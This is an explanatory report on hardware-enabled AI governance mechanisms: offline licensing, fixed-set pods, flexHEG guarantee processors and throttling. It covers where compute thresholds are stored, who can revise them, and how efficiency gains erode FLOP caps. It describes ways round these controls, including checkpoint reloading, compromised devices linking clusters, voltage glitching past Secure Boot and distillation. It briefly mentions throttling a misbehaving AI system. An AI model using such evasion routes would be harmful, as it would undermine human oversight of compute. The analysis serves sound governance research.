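# Who sets and revises the thresholds enforced by on-chip AI governance mechanisms

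## How a chip can enforce a threshold, and where the number is stored

An on-chip governance mechanism, often called a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a function in an AI chip's hardware or firmware that reports on, limits or blocks certain uses of the chip. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware, and the device's maker can usually update it. AI chips are specialized processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run large AI models. Training the largest models takes a great many of these chips, and very few firms can make them, so people who want to regulate AI now consider the chip itself a place to apply rules.

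Some rules enforced by chips would be numerical, such as one that stops a group of chips from training a model after a certain amount of computation. The number at which a rule takes effect is its threshold. Somebody has to choose that number, and somebody has to be able to change it later, because chips get faster and training methods get more efficient. Whoever chooses or changes it has considerable power over the chips' owners. The candidates include chip makers, governments that control chip exports, a treaty organization, and a council whose members must jointly sign each change.

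Most mechanisms for enforcing such thresholds are still only proposals, although their components are common. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that iPhone hardware already blocks the installation of unauthorized apps, and that Google uses on-chip features to check remotely that its data center chips are uncompromised. But commercial features like these rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who owns the chip and can take it apart. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness. Those that regulators could use immediately were mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records, site inspections and export controls. Off-switches built into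 the chip still needed research and development, and Ansari rated chip-level limits on networking as speculative.

### What the chip would count

The most familiar trigger is the total computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No chip enforced this requirement, and a later order revoked it in January 2025.

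A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, the same order of magnitude as Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 116 days. A counter on one chip is therefore of little use unless something adds its count to those from all the others.

A second possible trigger is bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, which requires very fast links. The H100's dedicated chip-to-chip connection, NVLink, carries about 900 gigabytes a second. A cap on the speed of such links would make large-scale training impractical without anyone having to know what the chips were computing.

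The third is cluster size, the number of chips working together. It is easier to check than total FLOP, but it is a rough substitute. A 10^26 FLOP training run would still be possible under a cap of 1,000 chips, but it would take a little over three years at full speed. That might deter a commercial developer, though perhaps not a patient government.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an international agreement could also set its threshold as a processing speed, in FLOP per second, and that the agreement would have to specify which types of chip it covered.

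### Offline licensing and the fixed set

Two of the best-known enforcement designs come from a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both designs and later refinements.

In offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid operating license, a signed digital permission that runs out. (This is separate from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship the chip abroad.) The license provider, perhaps a regulator, writes a short file that names one chip by its device number and states how much work the chip may do. The provider then signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which its maker has stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The chip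 also checks that the license names its own device number, so that an owner cannot copy one license to many chips, and that the license's serial number is higher than the last one it used, so that an owner cannot use a license twice.

A meter then counts down the allowance, which could be measured in hours of use, energy, arithmetic operations or data transfers. James Petrie, who worked out a detailed version of the scheme, argued for counting clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. When the allowance is gone, the chip slows down. In RAND's version, it falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. Intel already sells something similar, called Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock features of a processor they own.

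Offline licensing doesn't directly enforce a 10^26 FLOP limit on a training run, because it meters individual chips. A regulator could, for example, grant each of a developer's 10,000 chips an allowance of 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 10^26, and decline to renew the allowances until the developer had shown what the chips had been doing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making renewal depend on evidence of this kind.

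The fixed set limits bandwidth and cluster size together. An assembler groups chips into a pod, and each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the others in its pod. Several pods could still sit in the same building, but the slow links between them would make it hard to join them into one large training cluster. US regulators have shown interest in the idea. A request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, led to discussion of limiting bandwidth outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second, hundreds of times slower than NVLink.

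Chips fail often in large clusters, and they are awkward to replace in a pod with a fixed membership. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a looser alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of chips each chip can communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of the chips it talks to. A trusted body such as a regulator can raise or lower the cap, and the chips check periodically for a new value. They also describe an attack that works against either version, in which a few compromised devices could connect supposedly separate clusters and pass each one the averaged results it needs from the other.

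Nobody seems to have worked out what the bandwidth limit should be. Ansari, who reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. The second condition is hard to meet because scientific simulations also run on many tightly linked chips. O'Gara and colleagues list pod size and outside bandwidth among their open research questions. A figure such as 1 gigabyte a second may turn out to be sensible, but a body that had to set the threshold today would be guessing, while developers learn to train models over slower and slower connections.

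### The guarantee processor

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second, much simpler processor next to the AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this guarantee processor. It checks them against a ruleset, the rules and thresholds that the chip currently enforces, and can block work that would break a rule. If sensors detect that someone has opened the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip.

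The word "flexible" refers to the ruleset. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that decision-makers be able to change what the device checks "without retooling the hardware". Who those decision-makers are depends on how the device is configured. Petrie and colleagues describe options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

Unlike offline licensing, flexHEG could apply a 10^26 FLOP limit to the training run itself. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method:

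1. When a chip powers up, its guarantee processor takes a new session number and sets a counter to zero.
2. The counter rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, its whole log of counts travels with the data.
4. The receiving guarantee processor merges that log into its own, and where both logs have a figure for the same source it keeps the higher one.

The sum of the log is then the most computation that could have contributed to the data on that chip. Once the sum reaches 10^26 FLOP, the guarantee processor halts the work. The log keeps a separate entry for each source to prevent double counting. Suppose one chip spends 2,000 FLOP on a result and passes it to a second chip, which spends 1,000 more and passes it back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running tally would reach 5,000 because the first chip would add its own 2,000 again. A log covering a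 million sources takes up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could get around the limit by stopping just short of it, saving the half-trained model, and loading it again as if it were fresh data. To slow this down, Petrie and Aarne propose that the system treat outside data as new only once it is, say, three months old, unless an auditor has vouched for it. By their figures, reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The 10^26 limit therefore depends on a second number, the length of the delay, and whoever can shorten the delay can weaken the limit without changing it.

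A prototype monitors a chip's power use in fine detail, but there is no complete system with a hardened enclosure and reliable counting across thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

All these designs need some response when a chip reaches its limit, and most proposals assume an abrupt one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes slowing the chip more gradually, by restricting parts of its memory system to varying degrees while it runs. The paper identifies four such controls using a simulated Nvidia A100. Three of them act on the L2 cache, a shared store of recently used data. In the simulation, cutting one of the controlled resources to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance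 by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second.

The controls can also slow one stage of a language model's work more than another. Shrinking the cache badly slowed the stage in which the model reads its prompt but barely affected the stage in which it writes an answer. Adding delay to the cache did the reverse. But these tests all simulated models in use, and a threshold on training compute would need the same evidence for training. Ma and Forzani are mainly worried about a misbehaving AI system and did not set out to enforce a compute limit. They also leave open who would have the authority to trigger the throttle.

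For a training limit, graduated throttling would replace a single threshold with a schedule. Chips might run at full speed up to 10^26 FLOP, at half speed up to 2 × 10^26, and at a tenth of full speed beyond that. A mistake in the first number would do less damage, since a developer who crossed it would lose time but could still finish. But there would be more numbers to argue about.

### Five places to keep the number

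A 10^26 FLOP limit could sit in any of five places, and the choice among them largely settles who can revise it.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How fast | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent circuitry | The chip's designer, in a new design | Years | Keep the old number |
| Firmware | Whoever holds the firmware signing key, normally the maker | As long as it takes to write, test, sign and install an update | Change if the owner installs the update |
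| Signed parameter file | The parties whose signatures the firmware requires | As long as it takes to sign and install a small file | Change if the owner installs the file |
| Expiring license | The license provider | By the next renewal | Change, or lose most of their speed |
| Legal definition of covered chips | A legislature or regulator | When the new rule takes effect | Stay physically the same |

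**Permanent circuitry.** A designer can build the threshold into the silicon as a constant, either in the wiring or in memory that the factory sets permanently. Nobody can then change it, including a thief with a stolen key or a government that wants a different number. If 10^26 turns out to be too high, fixing it means designing a new chip and waiting for it to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to leading designs and having those chips displace their predecessors in frontier development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Changing one constant should take less design work, but the new chips would still have to displace the old ones, which accounts for 2.7 to 3.9 years of the estimate.

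Designers propose freezing the public key that determines whose signature counts, but few people propose freezing the threshold itself in this way. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each with the key built into its permanent memory. The key holder can then change the threshold as often as they like, but cannot be replaced.

One exception is the baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permitted uses to which a chip reverts when its current ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights for chip owners, and suggest it might permit any work on a cluster below some maximum size. That maximum would be a threshold that, by design, nobody could reliably revise, even to fix a flaw in it.

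**Firmware.** Many chips have Secure Boot, a feature that lets firmware run at start-up only if it carries a valid signature. The maker holds the secret signing key needed to produce those signatures. If the 10^26 limit is stored in the firmware, the maker can release a version that lowers it to 10^25, and chips already in data centers can run it. Rollback protection then prevents the owner from returning to the older version.

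It does not make the owner install the new version in the first place. Petrie and Aarne observe that voluntary updates are good enough when a chip only reports on its own use, since the report can include which rules were in force. They are not good enough for enforcement, because an owner who dislikes the new limit can keep the old firmware. Someone can also use a known physical attack, disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check so that unsigned firmware passes. Chip designers have defenses against this attack, though not every device includes them.

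**A signed parameter file** can store the limit separately from the firmware, which contains the counting logic and fixes the range of values it will accept. If the firmware accepts values from 10^25 to 10^27, for example, raising the limit from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 takes only a new file, but abolishing it takes new firmware.

The advantage is that the two kinds of change can have different approval rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority of the authorized parties, and a change to a parameter within its range a smaller majority. A new file is also easier to inspect than new code, since everyone can see that one number has changed. But somebody has to choose the range, and that choice may matter more than the setting within it. With a range from 10^25 to 10^27, the smaller majority could raise or lower the 10^26 limit by a factor of ten.

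The limit can also be stored in an expiring operating license, which may state how much work a chip can do before it needs a new one. To tighten the limit, the provider puts a smaller figure in the next license. Owners cannot ignore the change for long, because a chip without a current license slows down or stops. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiring licenses are the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a license that keeps it running.

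A license can also enforce a threshold stored in the chip's firmware. The license can specify the oldest firmware version the provider accepts, so that a chip still running the version with the 10^26 threshold stops when the provider starts requiring the next version. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a variant in which the ruleset itself expires, for example after three months. In both cases, the expiry period is the longest an owner can resist a change. Expiry also means that a provider can nearly halt a data center if it stops issuing licenses for any reason.

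The last place is outside the chip, in the law or agreement that defines which chips need the mechanism. A chip that falls outside the definition has no 10^26 limit. CNAS recommended building the mechanisms into all data center AI chips under US export control, so under that plan the control list would determine which chips need them. The list has its own thresholds, including one for total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

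Regulators can redraw such a definition fairly quickly. In October 2023, a year after the first controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) deleted the main technical paragraph in the entry for advanced AI chips, with its four subparagraphs, and replaced it with two simpler ones. Such a change requires no engineering work on chips, so it has no physical effect on those already sold. If a regulator widens the definition, older chips that now fall within it still have no guarantee processor. Their owners would have to retrofit one, perhaps in a spare expansion slot or in place of the network card. If the regulator narrows it, chips that left the factory with a 10^26 limit continue to enforce that limit until someone sends them a new limit.

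### Choosing, authorizing and delivering

Choosing a threshold, authorizing it and delivering it to the chips are separate powers, and a body that holds only the first cannot by itself change what the chips enforce. Suppose a group of governments agrees to lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. A chip checks only for a valid signature, not whether the number came from a lawful decision. If the chip maker holds the signing key, it could refuse to sign the new limit, or sign a number that no government agreed to. Even a correctly signed file must then be installed on chips in data centers, whose operators may prefer the old limit and can leave the file uninstalled unless a license is about to expire.

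## Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Even if every chip enforced a limit of 10^26 FLOP perfectly, the limit would grow weaker each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls in cost to chips that perform more operations per dollar and to training methods that need fewer operations. A FLOP threshold doesn't adjust for better methods, so two developers who both stop at 10^26 FLOP, one in 2024 and the other in 2026, may build very different models.

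### The halving formula

Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every h months. After t months, a cap of T FLOP admits results that would once have taken

T × 2^(t/h) FLOP.

If T = 10^26 FLOP and h = 8 months, the compute needed for a given result halves three times in two years. A developer who stays under the cap can then get a result that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP with the earlier methods, and this larger figure is the run's effective compute. The chips still stop every run at 10^26 operations, but the cap now permits eight times as much effective compute.

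To hold capability constant, a regulator has to lower the cap by the same factor, to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If h is 4 months instead of 8, two years contain six halvings, so the unchanged cap allows 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and the constant-capability cap falls to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same calculation applies to hardware. The cluster of 10,000 chips reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. Two years later, 1,250 of those chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time if h = 8, and about 156 could if h = 4.

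### Estimates of the halving time

The figure of eight months comes from history. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and had enough information to use 231 of them. Each result is a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as a model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), N, and more training data, D. To capture better methods, they let both terms shrink over time as well. With y as the number of years since a reference date, their equation is in essence

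loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a·y) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b·y).

The constants a and b measure how much better a later model performs than an earlier one of the same size with the same data. Dividing a by α gives the yearly growth in effective model size, and dividing b by β gives the growth in effective data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the sum of those two rates is the growth rate of effective compute.

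The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is wide for anyone who has to set a cap. After two years, a 10^26 FLOP limit adjusted to hold capability constant would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the halving time were 14.3 months, and about 2.5 × 10^24 if it were 4.5 months. Ho and colleagues warn against extrapolating far. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they did not directly observe a gain that large.

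A newer estimate suggests faster progress but is even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute alone adds, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. It attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. In its central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which makes h about 4.6 months. But the three families gave very different answers, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

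Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated the rate of efficiency progress to study whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips or staff. He pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. His central rate corresponds to a halving time of about nine months, with a range of roughly four to twenty. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all his other inputs combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold efficiency gains a year.

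| Estimate | What it covers | Halving time | Cap that holds 10^26-level capability constant after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 9 months | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Range for algorithmic efficiency | 4.6 to 12 months | 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

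The central estimates differ by a factor of nearly six, even before counting their error bars. A regulator could defend almost any cap in that range by choosing which paper to cite.

### Gains that depend on scale

There may be no single halving time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing the innovations thought to have produced it. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted a factor of 21.7.

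Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the advantage of transformers, the design behind today's language models, grew with compute. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. At a tiny budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only twentyfold.

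So an h measured at one scale may be wrong at another. Some of the apparently steady progress in methods may also come from developers using more compute each year, which gets more out of methods they already had. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If they are right, a cap that actually limited every developer's compute would lose its meaning more slowly than the formula predicts, because it would lengthen h. But this depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest test models had about 29 million parameters, and their study covers no innovations after 2023.

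The rate also seems to differ between skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score developers could reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They fitted the relationship on earlier models and checked it on later ones. Errors were below 2% on four benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. A cap might therefore stay meaningful much longer for one ability than for another, and a regulator worried about a specific danger would want the rate for that danger, not the average.

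### Faster progress at Anthropic

All these estimates are based on past data, and progress may have sped up since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

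METR's estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

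METR measured task performance rather than h, and performance rises when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses compute better. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so better methods are a likely cause. This doesn't mean that h has halved, because the change in h depends on how much of the earlier growth came from compute. Suppose compute and better methods had each supplied half of the earlier growth in the index, and compute went on contributing at the same pace. For total growth to double, the contribution from methods would have to triple, and h would fall to a third of its old value. The finding gives a regulator reason to suspect that historical values of h are now too long, but it doesn't provide a new value.

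### What a FLOP count leaves out

Better training methods are only one of the ways a fixed number drifts. Some of the others depend on what exactly the chips count.

Developers now get much of their models' improvement after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, improved models about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have. The 8.4-month figure excludes all gains made after pretraining. If a rule counts only pretraining, a developer can stay under 10^26 FLOP and do the rest of the training afterward. Counting every stage of training prevents this, but still leaves out the compute that a finished model uses each time it answers.

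The compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it are partly interchangeable. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. The reverse is also possible, so a developer held below a training cap might recover some of the lost performance by using more compute for each answer. The model would then be expensive to use, which matters a good deal to a company serving millions of customers but much less to someone who needs one good answer.

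Distillation creates a similar loophole. A developer trains a large model, then uses its outputs to train a small one, and the small model performs better than its own training compute would suggest. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. A chip-based counter would have to include the large model's compute in the small model's total. The flexHEG log could do so while the data stayed on participating chips. But if a developer stored the large model's outputs elsewhere for three months and then loaded them back, the scheme would treat them as new data with a compute count of zero.

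Lower-precision arithmetic makes the unit of computation ambiguous. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit or 32-bit ones, and language models still perform well with the less precise arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that hardware support for low-precision formats increased computation per dollar by up to a factor of ten. Neither a plain FLOP count nor one weighted by bit length is neutral between number formats. Under a plain count, an 8-bit multiplication uses as much of the allowance as a 32-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8-bit reaches the limit sooner and more cheaply but gets no extra operations. If the rule instead weights each operation by its bit length, as total processing performance does for chip speed, halving the precision doubles the number of operations the developer may perform.

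A limit on the number of chips weakens more obviously, because chips get faster. At present speeds, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take three years on a cluster capped at 1,000 chips. If the next generation is four times as fast, the same number of chips could finish the run in less than ten months. A cap on bandwidth also weakens as developers find ways to train with less communication between chips.

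Falling compute prices add to this effect when the concern is who can afford a given model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the price of each operation falls by a factor of 2.25 over two years. With h = 8, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP now needs an eighth as many operations, so its total cost falls by a factor of 18.

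### More developers cross the line

Developers keep using more compute, even as the amount needed for any given result falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a slower trend of about 3.5-fold a year, and estimates that the leading runs of 2026 use around 3 × 10^26 FLOP. By that estimate, chips enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP would already stop the largest training runs.

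If the threshold triggers an inspection or a license requirement instead, the number of models it covers should rise quickly. A developer whose largest training run uses a tenth of the leaders' compute is at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If its compute grows at either of those rates, it will cross 10^26 FLOP in nine to twelve months. A developer at a hundredth of the leaders' compute would cross in a little over two years at the faster rate and a little under three at the slower one.

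This projection assumes that current growth continues, and smaller developers may not keep pace with the leaders. Even so, a threshold meant to capture a few exceptional projects could cover much of the industry before the end of the decade. The regulator would have more work, and most of the newly covered developers would be training models well behind the frontier. Whether those models deserve the same scrutiny as the first models to cross the threshold depends on its purpose.

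### Following the frontier

Some supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this but deny that it makes thresholds useless. They point out that better methods help everyone, including the developers with the most compute.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives each person more performance for the same money. In their example, a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual all try to train a model with some new capability. As methods and chips improve, the large company succeeds first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to a better model. New dangers would therefore tend to appear first among a few big developers, where a government can watch for them.

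How long the others take depends on h. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a little over three halvings to match what the leader can do today. That takes about 27 months if h is 8 months and 13 if h is 4, or less if the developer's own budget grows. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use this interval to study each new capability and prepare defenses, for example by having the strongest models find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

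*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies the same reasoning to chips. It argues that an international scheme can probably succeed by governing the "ever-moving frontier", without having to defend a fixed capability limit forever. The scheme's member states would still have to monitor and renegotiate their thresholds.

Leaders are likely to stay ahead because they have been increasing their spending faster than others and now publish much less about their methods. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the leaders also get more out of each new method.

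The two aims call for opposite revisions, however, and leaving a cap at 10^26 achieves neither. To hold capability constant for two years with h = 8, a regulator must cut the cap to 1.25 × 10^25. To keep pace with the largest training runs over the same two years, it must raise the cap to between 1.2 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27, assuming those runs grow 3.5-fold to fivefold a year. The cap needed for the second aim is therefore 100 to 200 times higher than the cap needed for the first.

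The frontier argument works well for a threshold that triggers testing or a license, because the leaders can continue past it under supervision, but it works badly for a hard cap that applies to everyone. If no one may exceed 10^26 FLOP, the richest developer has no advantage in training compute over any rival that can afford 10^26, and the number of such rivals grows each year. The leaders might keep an edge through secret methods or by running more copies of their models, but the cap would have removed much of the lead the argument relies on.

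### When a fixed level of capability is dangerous

Moving the threshold with the frontier makes sense if danger is relative, so that last year's model is tolerable once this year's can be used to defend against it. But some dangers may not shrink as newer models appear. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen does not become safe because a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues concede this and call such capabilities offense-dominant. Their example is a protein-prediction model that helps someone design a toxic agent, for which a cure may not be easy to find even with a somewhat better model.

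Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute required to reach it halves every eight months, the requirement falls a hundredfold, to 10^24 FLOP, in about four and a half years. If it halves every four months, this takes a little over two years. One hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could then complete the run in about 116 days. A threshold that had risen with the frontier would be far too high to cover that run.

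The frontier argument weakens further when performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a far larger model would do almost no better. If a dangerous task also has a ceiling, smaller developers eventually match the leaders at it, and defenders can no longer count on having the better model. Defenders may still have more chips to run their models on, which helps with scanning software for flaws but perhaps not with stopping an epidemic.

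Some dangerous models may take far less compute to train than frontier models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3, a language model of the same period. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but a 10^26 FLOP threshold would be far too high to catch a specialized biological model. The threshold also has no effect once a developer publishes a model's parameters or a thief steals them, because anyone with a copy can use the model without training it.

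Lowering the threshold is the obvious response to an absolute danger, but it makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten asked which parts of an international agreement would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrank. They found that detection of hidden facilities would fail first, since satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. Monitoring known chips would remain fairly effective because inspectors or on-chip mechanisms check each one individually, although costs would rise as more people became able to break the rules. Tracking newly made chips would also remain effective because so few factories can produce them.

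A 10^26 run that lasts 116 days needs a facility of about that size. Two years later, with h = 8, a facility an eighth as large could produce the same model. Its owner would also have plenty of chips to choose from. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted by the research group Epoch AI have no known owner. If those chips have no mechanism that enforces a limit, lowering the threshold on every governed chip will not restrict their use.

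## Chip makers as the authority

A chip maker already has much of the power it would need to set thresholds, because its signing key lets it change any limit kept in firmware or block changes others want. Makers have this power because they need to stop other people from installing malicious firmware, not because a law or treaty gave it to them.

### From the signing key to the startup check

The signing key, also called the private key, and the public key stored in each chip are a pair of linked numbers. The maker usually keeps the signing key inside a guarded device that can sign files but never reveals the key.

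When engineers finish a firmware version, a program reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing a single digit, such as the 6 in 10^26, produces a completely different hash. The maker combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, and ships the signature with the firmware.

RSA, a common signature method, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Suppose the firmware's hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The maker raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. When a chip starts up, it raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of its firmware. If someone had edited the firmware so that its hash was 5, the numbers would not match and the chip would not run it. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this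 small, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

The chip makes this check in stages. A small program built permanently into the chip checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on until everything has loaded. Anyone with the private key can therefore replace a threshold stored in any of those pieces.

Makers may also control how outsiders find out which firmware a chip is running. Newer Nvidia data center chips measure their own state and sign the result with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, one of its online services then compares the measurements with reference values produced alongside each firmware build and returns a pass or a fail. A regulator who used this service to confirm that a data center had installed a new limit would be relying on Nvidia for both the limit and the check.

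### The GeForce mining limiter

Nvidia has already set one on-chip threshold. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its GeForce gaming graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because mining was so profitable that miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. Miners earned Ethereum by repeatedly computing hashes, and a card's hash rate is the number it can compute each second.

Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced for Nvidia that the GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and limit it to about half speed. The post appeared on February 18, a week before the card went on sale, and gave no reason for choosing half. It also launched a separate line of Nvidia processors for miners. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reported that mining-specific sales brought Nvidia $150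 million in the first quarter of that year.

The driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, detected mining. Owners can replace a driver, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would need to hack only one to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. An Nvidia spokesman, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, replied that the driver was only part of the system and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

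Nvidia then accidentally disabled the limiter in a test driver that it released to developers in March 2021. (TechRadar's *The light hash rate Nvidia RTX 3080 is real* attributes the release to one of Nvidia's partners, but the driver was Nvidia's own.) Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. The handshake did not block the driver because it was genuine.

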